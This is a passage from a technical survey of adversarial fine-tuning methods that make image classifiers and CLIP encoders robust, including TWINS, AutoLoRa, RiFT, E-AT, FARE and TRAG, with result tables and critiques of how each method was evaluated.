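| CIFAR-10 | 89.77% / 48.46% | 91.24% / 49.81% | 87.06% / 50.31% | 86.61% / 51.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.48% / 23.47% | 70.72% / 26.73% | 62.76% / 26.40% | 66.72% / 28.29% |
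| Caltech-256 | 75.90% / 43.85% | 76.86% / 43.69% | 69.70% / 43.39% | 71.12% / 41.77% |
| Birds | 65.74% / 22.82% | 68.09% / 22.33% | 58.92% / 22.21% | 60.72% / 22.68% |
| Dogs | 60.09% / 12.30% | 64.98% / 14.37% | 59.99% / 12.05% | 60.58% / 13.36% |

On average, adding TWINS to the classic loss raises clean accuracy by 2.2 points and robust accuracy by 1.2, while adding it to TRADES raises them by 1.5 and 0.7. On CIFAR-100, TWINS with the classic loss is slightly more robust than plain TRADES, and its clean accuracy is eight points higher.

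Much of the gain in robustness from TWINS comes from reducing robust overfitting. Liu and colleagues compared the best and final checkpoints of classic fine-tuning and TWINS under ten-step PGD. Averaged over the five datasets, TWINS leads by 1.8 points at the end of training but only 0.6 points when each method uses its best checkpoint. Early stopping would therefore provide about two-thirds of the benefit. The robust accuracy of classic fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 also varied with weight decay, from 44.67% to 48.46%, a wider range than the average gain from TWINS. TWINS was more robust than classic fine-tuning at all four weight decay settings tested.

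### AutoLoRa: a separate branch for clean images

In *AutoLoRa*, Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2023) measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of the clean cross-entropy and the robustness penalty during fine-tuning. It was low for TRADES and somewhat higher for TWINS, which was also more robust. They concluded that training the same weights for both aims makes fine-tuning unstable. As with AR-AT, though, low similarity alone doesn't prove that the two terms conflict.

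Their remedy uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune a large network cheaply. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a layer's weights, so a small number of new weights can adjust the whole layer. In AutoLoRa, clean images pass through the backbone with this adjustment, and adversarial images pass through the backbone without it. Write q(x) for the adjusted network's prediction on the clean image and p(x') for the plain network's prediction on the adversarial one. The loss is

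$$\lambda_1\,\text{CE}\big(q(x), y\big) + (1-\lambda_1)\,\text{CE}\big(p(x'), y\big) + \lambda_2\, D_{KL}\big(q(x) \parallel p(x')\big).$$

Training treats the backbone weights as constants when computing q(x), so the clean images update B and A but not the backbone. The backbone learns only from adversarial images, using the true label and the adjusted network's prediction as targets. As in LBGAT, the second target comes from a network specialised in clean images, but here the extra part has less than 5% as many weights as the backbone and is discarded after training. The two paths aren't fully separate, because they share the new output layer, which receives gradients from all three terms.

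AutoLoRa sets the loss weights automatically from s, the adjusted network's accuracy on clean training images, with λ₁ = 1 − s and λ₂ = 6s. At s = 0.5, the three terms have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. At s = 0.9, the weights are 0.1, 0.9 and 5.4. Training therefore concentrates on clean images first and relies more on the clean predictions as they improve. AutoLoRa also halves the learning rate when robust accuracy on held-out images stops improving, following the rule that AutoAttack uses for its step size.

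Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the same kind of robust ResNet-50 and averaged three runs. TRADES and TWINS used the settings that Liu and colleagues had found by grid search. These are clean and AutoAttack accuracies at 8/255:

| Dataset | TRADES | TWINS | AutoLoRa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.33% / 51.67% | 86.50% / 51.73% | 86.93% / 52.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.25% / 28.26% | 65.52% / 28.37% | 66.20% / 29.50% |
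| Textures | 52.99% / 23.35% | 54.22% / 23.88% | 53.35% / 25.59% |
| Dogs | 62.68% / 12.73% | 63.64% / 14.41% | 62.33% / 17.44% |
| Birds | 57.27% / 23.09% | 63.58% / 23.71% | 62.78% / 24.40% |
| Caltech-256 | 66.78% / 42.17% | 69.41% / 42.27% | 69.85% / 42.63% |

AutoLoRa is the most robust on every dataset, by an average of 1.7 points over TRADES and 1.2 over TWINS. Its clean accuracy is about two points higher than TRADES's and slightly lower than TWINS's. With a ResNet-18, AutoLoRa is again the most robust on all six datasets, while TWINS has slightly higher clean accuracy on each.

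Xu and colleagues chose every model's checkpoint by its accuracy under PGD on the test set. This slightly inflates all the results and removes much of the robust overfitting that TWINS is good at preventing. TWINS leads TRADES by only about 0.1 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Caltech-256, but its gains in clean accuracy are more convincing.

The source of AutoLoRa's gain is less certain. Its loss differs from TRADES in its separate branch, its cross-entropy on adversarial images and its changing weights. Xu and colleagues varied the size of the branch, the pretraining budget, the rule for the weights and the learning-rate schedule, but didn't test the new loss without the branch. The learning-rate schedule probably isn't responsible, because adding it to TWINS barely changed robust accuracy on three of four datasets and lowered it on the fourth.

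They also replaced the robust ResNet-18 with a normally pretrained one. On CIFAR-100, TRADES then reached only 30.62% clean accuracy and 13.33% under ten-step PGD, compared with 58.55% and 30.08% from the robust backbone. A clean term alone therefore doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning a normal backbone will succeed, although this test used a larger budget than the 40-backbone study. TWINS and AutoLoRa recovered most of the lost robustness on CIFAR-100, reaching 26.24% and 27.21% under PGD. On textures, which has only 2,760 training images, none of the three methods reached 10% from the normal backbone, while all three exceeded 23% from the robust one.

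## Fine-tuning a robust model on its own task: regaining accuracy and adding attacks

Fine-tuning can also start from a robust checkpoint and stay on the same dataset, either to regain clean accuracy or to add resistance to attacks that the original training left out. MeanSparse and MixedNUTS do not change the trained weights, but the methods below update them with a new loss, which can undo gains from the original loss.

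### How clean fine-tuning erodes robustness

Clean cross-entropy depends only on a network's predictions on clean images, so it does not penalize fragility. Gradient descent will therefore use any fragile feature that lowers this loss. In the example by Tsipras and colleagues, further training on clean data would make the robust classifier use the weak features, which an attacker can reverse.

Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, measured this effect in real networks. They divided a robust CIFAR-10 network into 17 blocks, reset the blocks nearest the output to random weights, and retrained only those on clean images. Resetting the final layers did not reduce robustness, but robustness dropped suddenly as they reset more blocks. They concluded that robustness comes mainly from the features computed in the earlier layers.

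They also fine-tuned whole networks on clean images, with a penalty on the distance between the new network's features and the original's. A robust CIFAR-100 network fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 with almost no penalty reached 89.07% clean accuracy but 0.61% under twenty-step PGD at 8/255. Freezing the features and training only the output layer gave 72.05% clean accuracy and 17.70% under the same attack.

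On the network's own dataset, the damage was much smaller. The table shows clean accuracy and accuracy under twenty-step PGD for different penalty weights:

| Penalty weight | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 87.25% / 45.84% | 59.87% / 22.76% |
| 0.00001 | 88.16% / 45.31% | 61.53% / 21.83% |
| 0.0001 | 87.81% / 46.54% | 61.38% / 23.95% |
| 0.001 | 87.31% / 46.27% | 60.17% / 24.31% |

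Robustness more likely survived because the clean loss had little to change than because of the smallest penalty. Yang and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network can already fit its clean training images almost perfectly. Even a penalty weight a hundred times larger preserved only 4.70% robust accuracy when the network moved from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10.

With a weight of 0.0001, both clean and robust accuracy improved. But part of the gain in robustness depends on the attack. Under an attack that uses the logits directly instead of the cross-entropy, robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose by 0.24 points, compared with 1.19 under PGD. The method takes little compute because it attacks no images and Shafahi and colleagues computed the original features only once.

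Pruning can make clean fine-tuning more harmful. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) removed parts of each layer of a robust ResNet-18, then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Robustness fell much faster than clean accuracy, even when the fine-tuning used adversarial images.

### Robust critical fine-tuning

In *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) look for the layer whose weights matter least to robustness and train it on clean images. Their method, robust critical fine-tuning (RiFT), freezes the other layers instead of penalising changes to the features.

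They score each layer by how much damage a small change to its weights could do. Let R(θ) be the average cross-entropy on attacked images, and let Δ be a change to the weights θᵢ of layer i alone. The score, called module robust criticality, is

$$\text{MRC}_i = \max_{\lVert \Delta \rVert_2 \,\le\, 0.1\,\lVert \theta_i \rVert_2} R(\theta + \Delta) - R(\theta).$$

The limit of 0.1 means that the change can be at most a tenth as long as the layer's weight vector. The full method works as follows:

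1. Attack the images once with ten-step PGD and keep the perturbed copies.
2. For each layer, take ten rounds of gradient ascent on its weights to raise the loss on those copies, staying within the limit. The increase in loss is the layer's score.
3. Choose the layer with the lowest score, freeze the others, and train it for ten epochs with cross-entropy on clean images.
4. Mix the old and new weights as (1 − α)θ_old + αθ_new, trying values of α in steps of 0.05. Keep the mixture with the highest clean accuracy among those whose robust accuracy is at most 0.1 points below the original's.

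The scores vary widely between layers. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the worst change to one layer in the second group of blocks raised the loss by 0.09 and lowered robust accuracy by 2.86 points. The worst change to a layer in the fourth group raised the loss by 12.94 and lowered robust accuracy by 53.03 points, to nearly zero.

Zhu and colleagues prove that fine-tuning within the weight limit can't raise the adversarial loss by more than the score. This follows from the definition, since the score measures the damage from the worst change within that limit. But the guarantee doesn't cover the method in practice, because fine-tuning doesn't enforce the limit and the score is computed with images perturbed for the old weights. An attacker would make new ones for the changed weights, so the true score can be higher than the computed one.

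The new loss keeps nothing from the old one. Robustness has to survive through the frozen layers and the mixing of weights. These are the clean accuracies and the accuracies under ten-step PGD at 8/255, averaged over three runs:

| Original training | CIFAR-10: before | CIFAR-10: after | CIFAR-100: before | CIFAR-100: after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classic, ResNet-18 | 81.46% / 53.63% | 83.44% / 53.65% | 57.10% / 30.15% | 58.74% / 30.17% |
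| Classic, WideResNet-34-10 | 87.41% / 55.40% | 87.89% / 55.41% | 62.35% / 31.66% | 64.56% / 31.64% |
| TRADES, ResNet-18 | 81.54% / 53.31% | 81.87% / 53.30% | 57.44% / 30.20% | 57.78% / 30.22% |
| MART, ResNet-18 | 76.77% / 56.90% | 77.14% / 56.92% | 51.46% / 31.47% | 52.42% / 31.48% |
| TRADES with SCORE, ResNet-18 | 84.20% / 54.59% | 85.65% / 54.62% | 54.83% / 29.49% | 57.63% / 29.50% |

Robust accuracy hardly changes in any row, but α is chosen so that it can't fall by more than 0.1 points. The meaningful result is therefore the gain in clean accuracy, about two points for the classic ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 but only a third of a point for TRADES.

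The gain for TRADES is so small that a slightly lower β might achieve the same. If clean and robust accuracy trade off as they did between β = 5 and β = 4 in the original ResNet-18 experiments, a 0.33-point gain in clean accuracy would lower robust accuracy by about 0.11 points, which is close to the loss that RiFT's rule allows. TRADES may benefit less because its loss already contains the clean cross-entropy, but that can't be the whole reason, since MART has no such term and gained only 0.37 points on CIFAR-10.

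Accuracy on images corrupted by effects such as noise, blur and fog also rose, by 2.13 points for the classic ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and by 0.67 points for TRADES.

It isn't clear how much the choice of layer matters. For the classic ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, training all layers gave 83.56% clean and 52.66% robust accuracy, and training the most critical layer gave 83.36% and 52.48%. RiFT's robust accuracy was higher, at 53.65%, but it comes from the mixture of old and new weights that satisfied the robustness rule. The other two results break that rule, although a small enough α would satisfy it for any layer. A fair comparison would apply that rule to every choice of layer. On CIFAR-100, training a critical layer also improved both clean accuracy and robustness along part of the path between the old and new weights.

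The evaluation is also weak. Zhu and colleagues ran ten-step PGD three times and kept the lowest accuracy, but they didn't use AutoAttack. Clean cross-entropy encourages confident predictions, which shrink the gradient that PGD follows, so robustness under a stronger attack could have fallen unnoticed. They also appear to have used test accuracy to choose both the fine-tuned weights and α. This favours the modified network, and the bias matters most when gains are as small as those for TRADES.

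Scoring a network with n layers takes about as much computation as 5n passes through the data. A ResNet-18 has about 20 layers, so this is roughly 100 passes, or nine epochs of adversarial training with ten PGD steps. The original training took 110 epochs. The ten clean epochs add little computation, but testing each mixture for robustness requires further attacks.

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) does the opposite of RiFT by training only the parameters that matter most to robustness, on adversarial images. It doesn't start from a TRADES checkpoint, and no other work from 2026 appears to fine-tune a TRADES checkpoint with a different loss.

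### Adding norms in a few epochs

Some older experiments continue training from TRADES checkpoints to make the models robust to more kinds of attack. Most robust networks resist perturbations in only one norm. A ResNet-18 with classic adversarial training for ℓ∞ perturbations had 48.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 and 59.8% at ℓ2 0.5, but only 7.7% at an ℓ1 budget of 12. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all changes, so this budget lets an attacker move 12 colour values across their full range. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ1 norm of about 96, so ℓ∞ training and ℓ1 training cover very different perturbations.

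Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models*, fine-tuned robust networks to resist attacks in all three norms. They measured success by union accuracy, the share of images a network classifies correctly under every attack. An existing method, MAX, attacks each image in all three norms and trains on the attack with the highest loss. It takes about three times as long as ordinary adversarial training.

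Their own method, extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT), uses only the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks. For a linear classifier, robustness in these two norms also gives robustness in ℓ2. Suppose the classifier has weights w and an input has a score m above the decision threshold. The worst ℓ1 perturbation lowers the score by ε₁ times the largest weight, and the worst ℓ∞ perturbation lowers it by ε∞ times the sum of the weights, ignoring signs. If neither reaches m, then

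$$\lVert w \rVert_2^2 \;\le\; \max_i |w_i| \,\sum_i |w_i| \;<\; \frac{m}{\epsilon_1}\cdot\frac{m}{\epsilon_\infty}.$$

The ℓ2 distance to the boundary is m/‖w‖₂, so it is greater than √(ε₁ε∞). With the CIFAR-10 budgets, this bound is about 0.61, which exceeds the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Without the linearity assumption, robustness in ℓ1 and ℓ∞ guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only about 0.22.

Deep networks aren't linear, so Croce and Hein tested the idea by varying ε₁ and ε∞ while holding their product constant. The guarantee that doesn't assume linearity ranged from 0.13 to 0.44 across these settings, but the networks' measured ℓ2 robustness stayed similar, as expected from the linear argument.

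E-AT attacks each batch in one norm, choosing the norm with probability proportional to the network's recent error under that attack. If the errors are 90% for ℓ1 and 50% for ℓ∞, about 64% of batches use the ℓ1 attack. The loss compares the prediction on the attacked image with the true label, as in classic adversarial training. Fine-tuning a TRADES checkpoint this way drops the clean term and the KL penalty.

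Croce and Hein fine-tuned the ResNet-18 for three epochs with each method and averaged five runs:

| Method | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union | Seconds per epoch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 83.7% | 48.1% | 59.8% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 151 |
| MAX | 82.2% | 45.2% | 67.0% | 46.1% | 42.2% | 466 |
| Random choice of norm | 83.5% | 43.5% | 68.0% | 47.4% | 41.0% | 161 |
| E-AT | 82.7% | 44.3% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 42.2% | 160 |

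E-AT matched MAX's union accuracy in a third of the time, but its clean accuracy was one point lower and its ℓ∞ robustness 3.8 points lower. Its union accuracy was 1.2 points higher than with random choice among the three norms, a modest gain given a standard deviation of 0.8 points between its runs. Training with E-AT from random weights gave 42.4%, so three epochs of fine-tuning were almost as good as full training.

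Larger networks gained more union accuracy but also lost more of their original robustness. Gowal and colleagues trained a WideResNet-70-16 with TRADES and extra real images. Three epochs of fine-tuning raised its union accuracy from 8.1% to 51.2% but lowered its ℓ∞ accuracy from 65.6% to 54.3%. Training it only against ℓ1 attacks raised ℓ1 accuracy to 70.2% but cut ℓ∞ accuracy to 33.9%. On ImageNet, one epoch of E-AT raised a small vision transformer's union accuracy from 2.7% to 26.7% and lowered its clean accuracy from 72.8% to 68.0%.

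These tests used the two versions of Auto-PGD from AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein had earlier found sufficient for adversarially trained networks. That makes the evaluation much stronger than RiFT's, but the results for large CIFAR-10 networks cover only 1,000 test images, so their sampling error is about 1.6 points.

*RAMP* (2024) adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss to preserve more of the original robustness. The penalty pulls predictions under the new norm's attack towards those under the old norm's attack for some of the images in a batch. After one epoch of fine-tuning an ℓ∞-robust network, union accuracy on the training images was 14% higher than with E-AT and 28% higher than with ℓ1 attacks alone.

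Mixing the weights of several models is another way to control the balance. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, fine-tuned copies of one robust WideResNet-28-10 for different norms and averaged their weights. Changing the proportions shifts robustness smoothly from one norm to another without further training. On CIFAR-10, the best mixture had 42.0% union accuracy, compared with 47.2% for MAX, so training on all the attacks together worked better.

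Averaging weights can also improve robustness in the original norm. On CIFAR-10, a mixture of 90% ℓ∞-robust weights and 10% weights fine-tuned for ℓ2 was more robust to ℓ∞ attacks than the original network. Croce and colleagues also fine-tuned a robust ImageNet transformer on clean images and averaged its weights with the original's, which gave a similar choice between clean and robust accuracy. In all these mixtures, the copies must start from the same robust model so that their weights correspond.

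### Adding attacks as they appear

A deployed model may face an attack that nobody knew about during training. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) train a network against one attack and fine-tune it for ten epochs each time a new attack appears. The attacks include StAdv, which shifts parts of an image slightly, and ReColor, which changes the image's colours.

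Their loss keeps the cross-entropy of classic adversarial training and adds a penalty on the distance between clean and adversarial logits. With h for the logits and C(x) for the images that the current attack can produce from x, it is

$$\text{CE}\big(h(x'), y\big) + \lambda \max_{x'' \in C(x)} \lVert h(x'') - h(x) \rVert_2.$$

A multi-step attack finds x', and a separate single-step attack finds x''. Dai and colleagues note the loss's similarity to TRADES, which uses KL divergence instead of Euclidean distance. TRADES also applies its classification term to the clean image, whereas this loss applies it to the adversarial one. The penalty is also very close to adversarial logit pairing, which squares the Euclidean distance.

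The motivation is a bound on how much worse one attack can be than another. Let L₁ and L₂ be the average losses under two attacks, and let d₁(x) and d₂(x) be the farthest that each attack can move the logits of image x. For n randomly drawn images, the following holds with probability at least 1 − ρ:

$$L_1 - L_2 \le \frac{M_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(d_1(x_i) + d_2(x_i)\big) + M_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}}.$$

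M₁ limits how fast the loss can change with the logits, and M₂ is the largest possible loss. The proof uses the triangle inequality. The distance between the two adversarial predictions is at most the sum of their distances from the clean prediction, so the logits differ by at most d₁ + d₂ and the loss by at most M₁(d₁ + d₂). The last term accounts for measuring the distances on a sample instead of the whole distribution.

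A smaller logit distance under either attack therefore tightens the bound. But the bound limits only the gap between the two losses, and a network that gives the same logits for every image would have no gap and no useful accuracy. Training against one attack also doesn't directly control the distance for an unknown attack. The theorem requires a loss with a fixed upper limit, which cross-entropy doesn't have. Classification error has one, but it jumps at the decision boundary and so has no finite M₁. The theorem is best read as a reason to try the penalty, and evidence that the penalty works has to come from experiments.

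Dai and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 against ℓ2 attacks, then introduced StAdv, ℓ∞ and ReColor in turn. "New only" means fine-tuning on just the latest attack, and "sampled" means choosing one known attack for each batch with E-AT's sampling rule. The union column counts all four attacks, including those not yet introduced, and the hours are for the latest stage alone:

| Stage and method | Clean | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | ReColor | Union | Hours |
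| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ2 training | 91.17% | 69.70% | 2.08% | 28.41% | 44.94% | 1.24% | 8.68 |
| ℓ2 training, with penalty | 89.43% | 69.84% | 48.23% | 34.00% | 65.46% | 31.27% | 17.17 |
| After StAdv, new only | 80.89% | 45.45% | 54.50% | 6.09% | 41.98% | 5.87% | 2.78 |
| After StAdv, new only, with penalty | 87.24% | 62.22% | 61.50% | 21.40% | 70.87% | 21.14% | 4.24 |
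| After all four, sampled | 86.64% | 68.76% | 44.81% | 36.02% | 68.05% | 29.44% | 2.34 |
| After all four, sampled, with penalty | 87.62% | 68.14% | 58.50% | 36.39% | 72.35% | 34.92% | 3.35 |
| After all four, MAX | 83.64% | 66.21% | 57.53% | 37.77% | 69.32% | 36.02% | 8.45 |

The penalty greatly reduced forgetting. Fine-tuning on StAdv alone lowered ℓ2 accuracy by 24.3 points without the penalty and by 7.6 points with it. But the model still needed to keep training on earlier attacks. When Dai and colleagues trained only on the newest attack at each step, StAdv accuracy fell from 61.50% to 25.77% by the end of the sequence, even with the penalty.

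The penalty lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points in the initial training, but after all four attacks had been added, the sampled version was one point more accurate on clean images with the penalty than without it. The networks fine-tuned with the penalty had also been trained with it initially, so the results after fine-tuning combine its effects in both phases. In a separate test on Imagenette, Dai and colleagues used the penalty only during fine-tuning. It improved union accuracy for most of 144 pairs of old and new attacks, by up to 8.66 points.

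The large gains on attacks that the network had not been trained on need more testing. Dai and colleagues used full AutoAttack for the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ results in the table, but only 20 optimisation steps for StAdv and ReColor. Adversarial logit pairing also looked robust under short attacks but failed under longer ones, so the rise in StAdv accuracy from 2.08% to 48.23% may be partly due to gradient masking. Masking probably does not explain the whole rise, because ℓ∞ accuracy under AutoAttack also rose, from 28.41% to 34.00%, before any ℓ∞ training.

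The sampled version with the penalty saves computing time on updates after the initial training, but not over the whole sequence. Its updates took 9.7 hours, compared with 18.1 for MAX fine-tuning, so it suits a defender who has to respond quickly to new attacks. The whole sequence took 26.9 hours, compared with 26.8 for classic training followed by MAX fine-tuning, which reached slightly higher union accuracy but four points lower clean accuracy.

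Training from scratch with MAX on all four attacks took 61.1 hours and gave 84.30% clean and 37.44% union accuracy. On CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, training from scratch also gave better results than fine-tuning in sequence.

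## Adding robustness to pretrained models that lack it (CLIP and others)

Most public pretrained models, including CLIP, have little robustness. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, can classify images for many tasks without training on any of them. Adversarial fine-tuning with labels from one dataset can make it resist attacks on that dataset's classes, but those labels don't cover the classes in other datasets. Newer losses therefore protect clean accuracy by keeping the fine-tuned model close to the original, with or without labels.

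### How CLIP classifies images

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and captions into vectors called embeddings. OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million captioned images to give matching images and captions similar embeddings. To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption such as "A photo of a cat" for each class, and CLIP picks the class whose caption embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding. A softmax over the similarities gives class probabilities. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model needs no training images for the task.

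Here, φ(x) is the embedding from the encoder being fine-tuned and φ₀(x) is the embedding from the original encoder, with p(x) and p₀(x) the corresponding class probabilities. The methods below train only the image encoder, and all perturbation budgets use the ℓ∞ norm.

CLIP has almost no robustness of its own. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh et al., 2024) tested the large ViT-L/14 version on 13 zero-shot datasets, where it averaged 73.1% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy at 2/255.

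### TeCoA and FARE

TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training, is classic adversarial training with CLIP's text embeddings as a fixed output layer. Its loss is CE(p(x'), y), usually computed over ImageNet's classes. *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (Mao, Geng and colleagues, 2022) reported that TeCoA raised average robust accuracy across ImageNet and 15 zero-shot datasets by more than 31 points.

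Schlarmann and colleagues point out two weaknesses of TeCoA. It trains the encoder against only the ImageNet class texts, so it can distort the embeddings that other classes depend on. It also doesn't constrain the length of the embedding, because cosine similarity depends only on direction. Models such as LLaVA, which feed CLIP's embeddings into a language model, use the length as well.

Their alternative, FARE, needs neither labels nor texts:

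$$\max_{x' \in B(x,\epsilon)} \lVert \varphi(x') - \varphi_0(x) \rVert_2^2$$

FARE trains the encoder to give an attacked image the embedding that the original encoder gave the clean image. By the triangle inequality, the distance in this loss is at most the sum of how far the attack moves the new encoder's embedding and how far the new encoder's clean embedding has drifted from the original. FARE therefore covers both aims of TRADES in one term, but it has no weight to balance them. LBGAT with a pretrained, fixed natural network has almost the same loss, except that it matches logits instead of embeddings.

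Schlarmann and colleagues also proved that a small drift changes the cosine similarity to any text by only a small amount. Their fine-tuning took two epochs on ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. They tested ViT-L/14 with two attacks from AutoAttack, running each for 100 steps:

| Encoder (training budget) | ImageNet: clean / 2/255 | Zero-shot clean | Zero-shot 2/255 | Zero-shot 4/255 |
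| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original CLIP | 74.9% / 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 80.2% / 62.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE (2/255) | 74.2% / 46.1% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 75.2% / 60.6% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE (4/255) | 70.4% / 52.4% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

TeCoA does much better on ImageNet, which it trained on with labels. On the other datasets, FARE's clean accuracy is about seven points higher when both train with the same perturbation budget, but when that budget is 2/255, FARE is 6.5 points less robust at the larger test budget. It is fairer to compare FARE trained at 4/255 with TeCoA trained at 2/255, because their zero-shot clean accuracy is similar. In that comparison, FARE is more robust at both test budgets.

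PCAM, a dataset of medical images in two classes, distorts these averages. FARE trained at 4/255 scores about 50% on it with or without an attack, as would a model that always gave the same answer. Without PCAM, FARE's half-point lead over TeCoA at 4/255 disappears (31.0% against 30.9%), and its lead over TeCoA trained at 2/255 shrinks to 1.6 points under the smaller attack and 3.1 under the larger.

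Staying close to the original model on ImageNet photographs doesn't preserve accuracy on every kind of image. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, clean accuracy fell from 62.6% to about 26% with both methods at 2/255.

FARE is most useful when other software already depends on CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced LLaVA's image encoder without retraining the rest of the model. They ran a 10,000-step attack at 4/255 to make LLaVA output a chosen sentence. The attack succeeded on all 150 attempts with the original encoder and on none with TeCoA or FARE trained at 4/255. On clean images, LLaVA's average score across four captioning and question-answering tasks was 76.2 with the original encoder, 65.0 with FARE and 55.2 with TeCoA.

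### PMG-AFT: labels, the original model and clean inputs

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, kept TeCoA's loss and added two KL terms:

$$\text{CE}\big(p(x'), y\big) + \alpha\, D_{KL}\big(p(x') \parallel p_0(x')\big) + \beta\, D_{KL}\big(p(x') \parallel p(x)\big)$$

The α term keeps the prediction close to the original model's, and the β term is the TRADES penalty with its arguments reversed. Both weights are 1.

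The two terms do different jobs. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP, ViT-B/32, on Tiny ImageNet and averaged its accuracy over 16 datasets, using ten-step PGD at 1/255:

| Loss | Clean | Robust (PGD) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TeCoA | 46.99% | 26.96% |
| With the original-model term | 58.28% | 28.44% |
| With both terms | 55.72% | 32.04% |

Nearly all the gain in clean accuracy comes from the original model. The TRADES-like penalty then raises robustness by 3.6 points and lowers clean accuracy by 2.6 points.

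The α term uses the original model's prediction on the *attacked* image, which is an odd choice. The original model is fragile, and at the start of training it is identical to the model under attack, so a successful attack also corrupts the target. This may explain why matching embeddings by squared distance worked badly in the paper's tests (38.32% clean and 22.90% robust accuracy), although it works well in FARE, which takes its target from the clean image.

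The PGD results overstate robustness by a wide margin. Under AutoAttack, average robust accuracy fell from 31.95% to 17.91% for PMG-AFT and from 26.96% to 10.33% for TeCoA, whereas the original TRADES model lost only 3.5 points on CIFAR-10. The PGD attack seems to have been weak, since it left even the original CLIP with 17.38% accuracy, which AutoAttack reduced to 1.74%. PMG-AFT still beats TeCoA by 7.6 points under AutoAttack.

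### Newer comparisons from 2026

Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, compared these losses with their own method, TRAG. They fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested on 16 datasets with the same two attacks that Schlarmann and colleagues used, but for 20 steps each. Training and test budgets match in every column, and each cell gives clean and robust accuracy:

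| Loss | ViT-B/32, 1/255 | ViT-B/32, 2/255 | ViT-B/32, 4/255 | ViT-L/14, 2/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TeCoA | 56.31% / 38.43% | 49.20% / 26.33% | 37.45% / 13.95% | 64.12% / 39.99% |
| PMG-AFT | 59.58% / 42.72% | 54.08% / 31.99% | 42.01% / 17.59% | 63.85% / 43.40% |
| FARE | 61.90% / 38.66% | 57.09% / 29.34% | 47.74% / 17.88% | 69.06% / 45.03% |
| TRAG | 63.66% / 44.39% | 59.60% / 35.09% | 54.55% / 22.18% | 70.78% / 49.54% |

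FARE always has higher clean accuracy than PMG-AFT. On the small encoder, PMG-AFT is more robust at the two lower budgets, and FARE is slightly more robust at 4/255. On the large encoder, FARE is more robust by 1.6 points. The TeCoA baseline looks poorly tuned. Its robust accuracy on ImageNet with ViT-B/32 is 23.25%, slightly below FARE's, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues found TeCoA 16 points ahead of FARE on that dataset with the larger encoder. Each baseline was trained with its own published settings.

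TRAG combines TeCoA's loss with a penalty on drift from the original clean embedding. Cui and colleagues explain the penalty by comparing two existing ways of staying close to the original. Write Δr for the drift after scaling both embeddings to length 1. Matching embeddings penalises the squared length of Δr, so every direction counts equally. Matching predictions with KL divergence gives approximately

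$$\frac{1}{4\tau^2}\sum_{i,j} p_{0,i}\,p_{0,j}\,\big((s_i - s_j)^\top \Delta r\big)^2,$$

where the s are the text embeddings of the classes, p₀,ᵢ is the original model's probability for class i on the clean image, and τ is CLIP's softmax temperature. This is the weighted squared error on logit gaps from the DKL loss. It penalises only drift that changes the similarity to one listed class relative to another, and it nearly ignores pairs of classes that the original model considers unlikely. Drift that would confuse two breeds of dog costs almost nothing on a picture of a car.

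TRAG makes small changes to the text encoder's input, measures how the text embeddings move, and penalises image drift most in those directions. With the rest of the training unchanged, replacing plain embedding matching with this penalty raised clean accuracy from 58.69% to 59.60% and robust accuracy from 34.44% to 35.09%. Most of TRAG's lead over FARE seems to come from using both labels and a drift penalty, since a model trained with labels and plain embedding matching is already five points more robust than FARE. The training settings also differ, including five epochs for TRAG and two for FARE.

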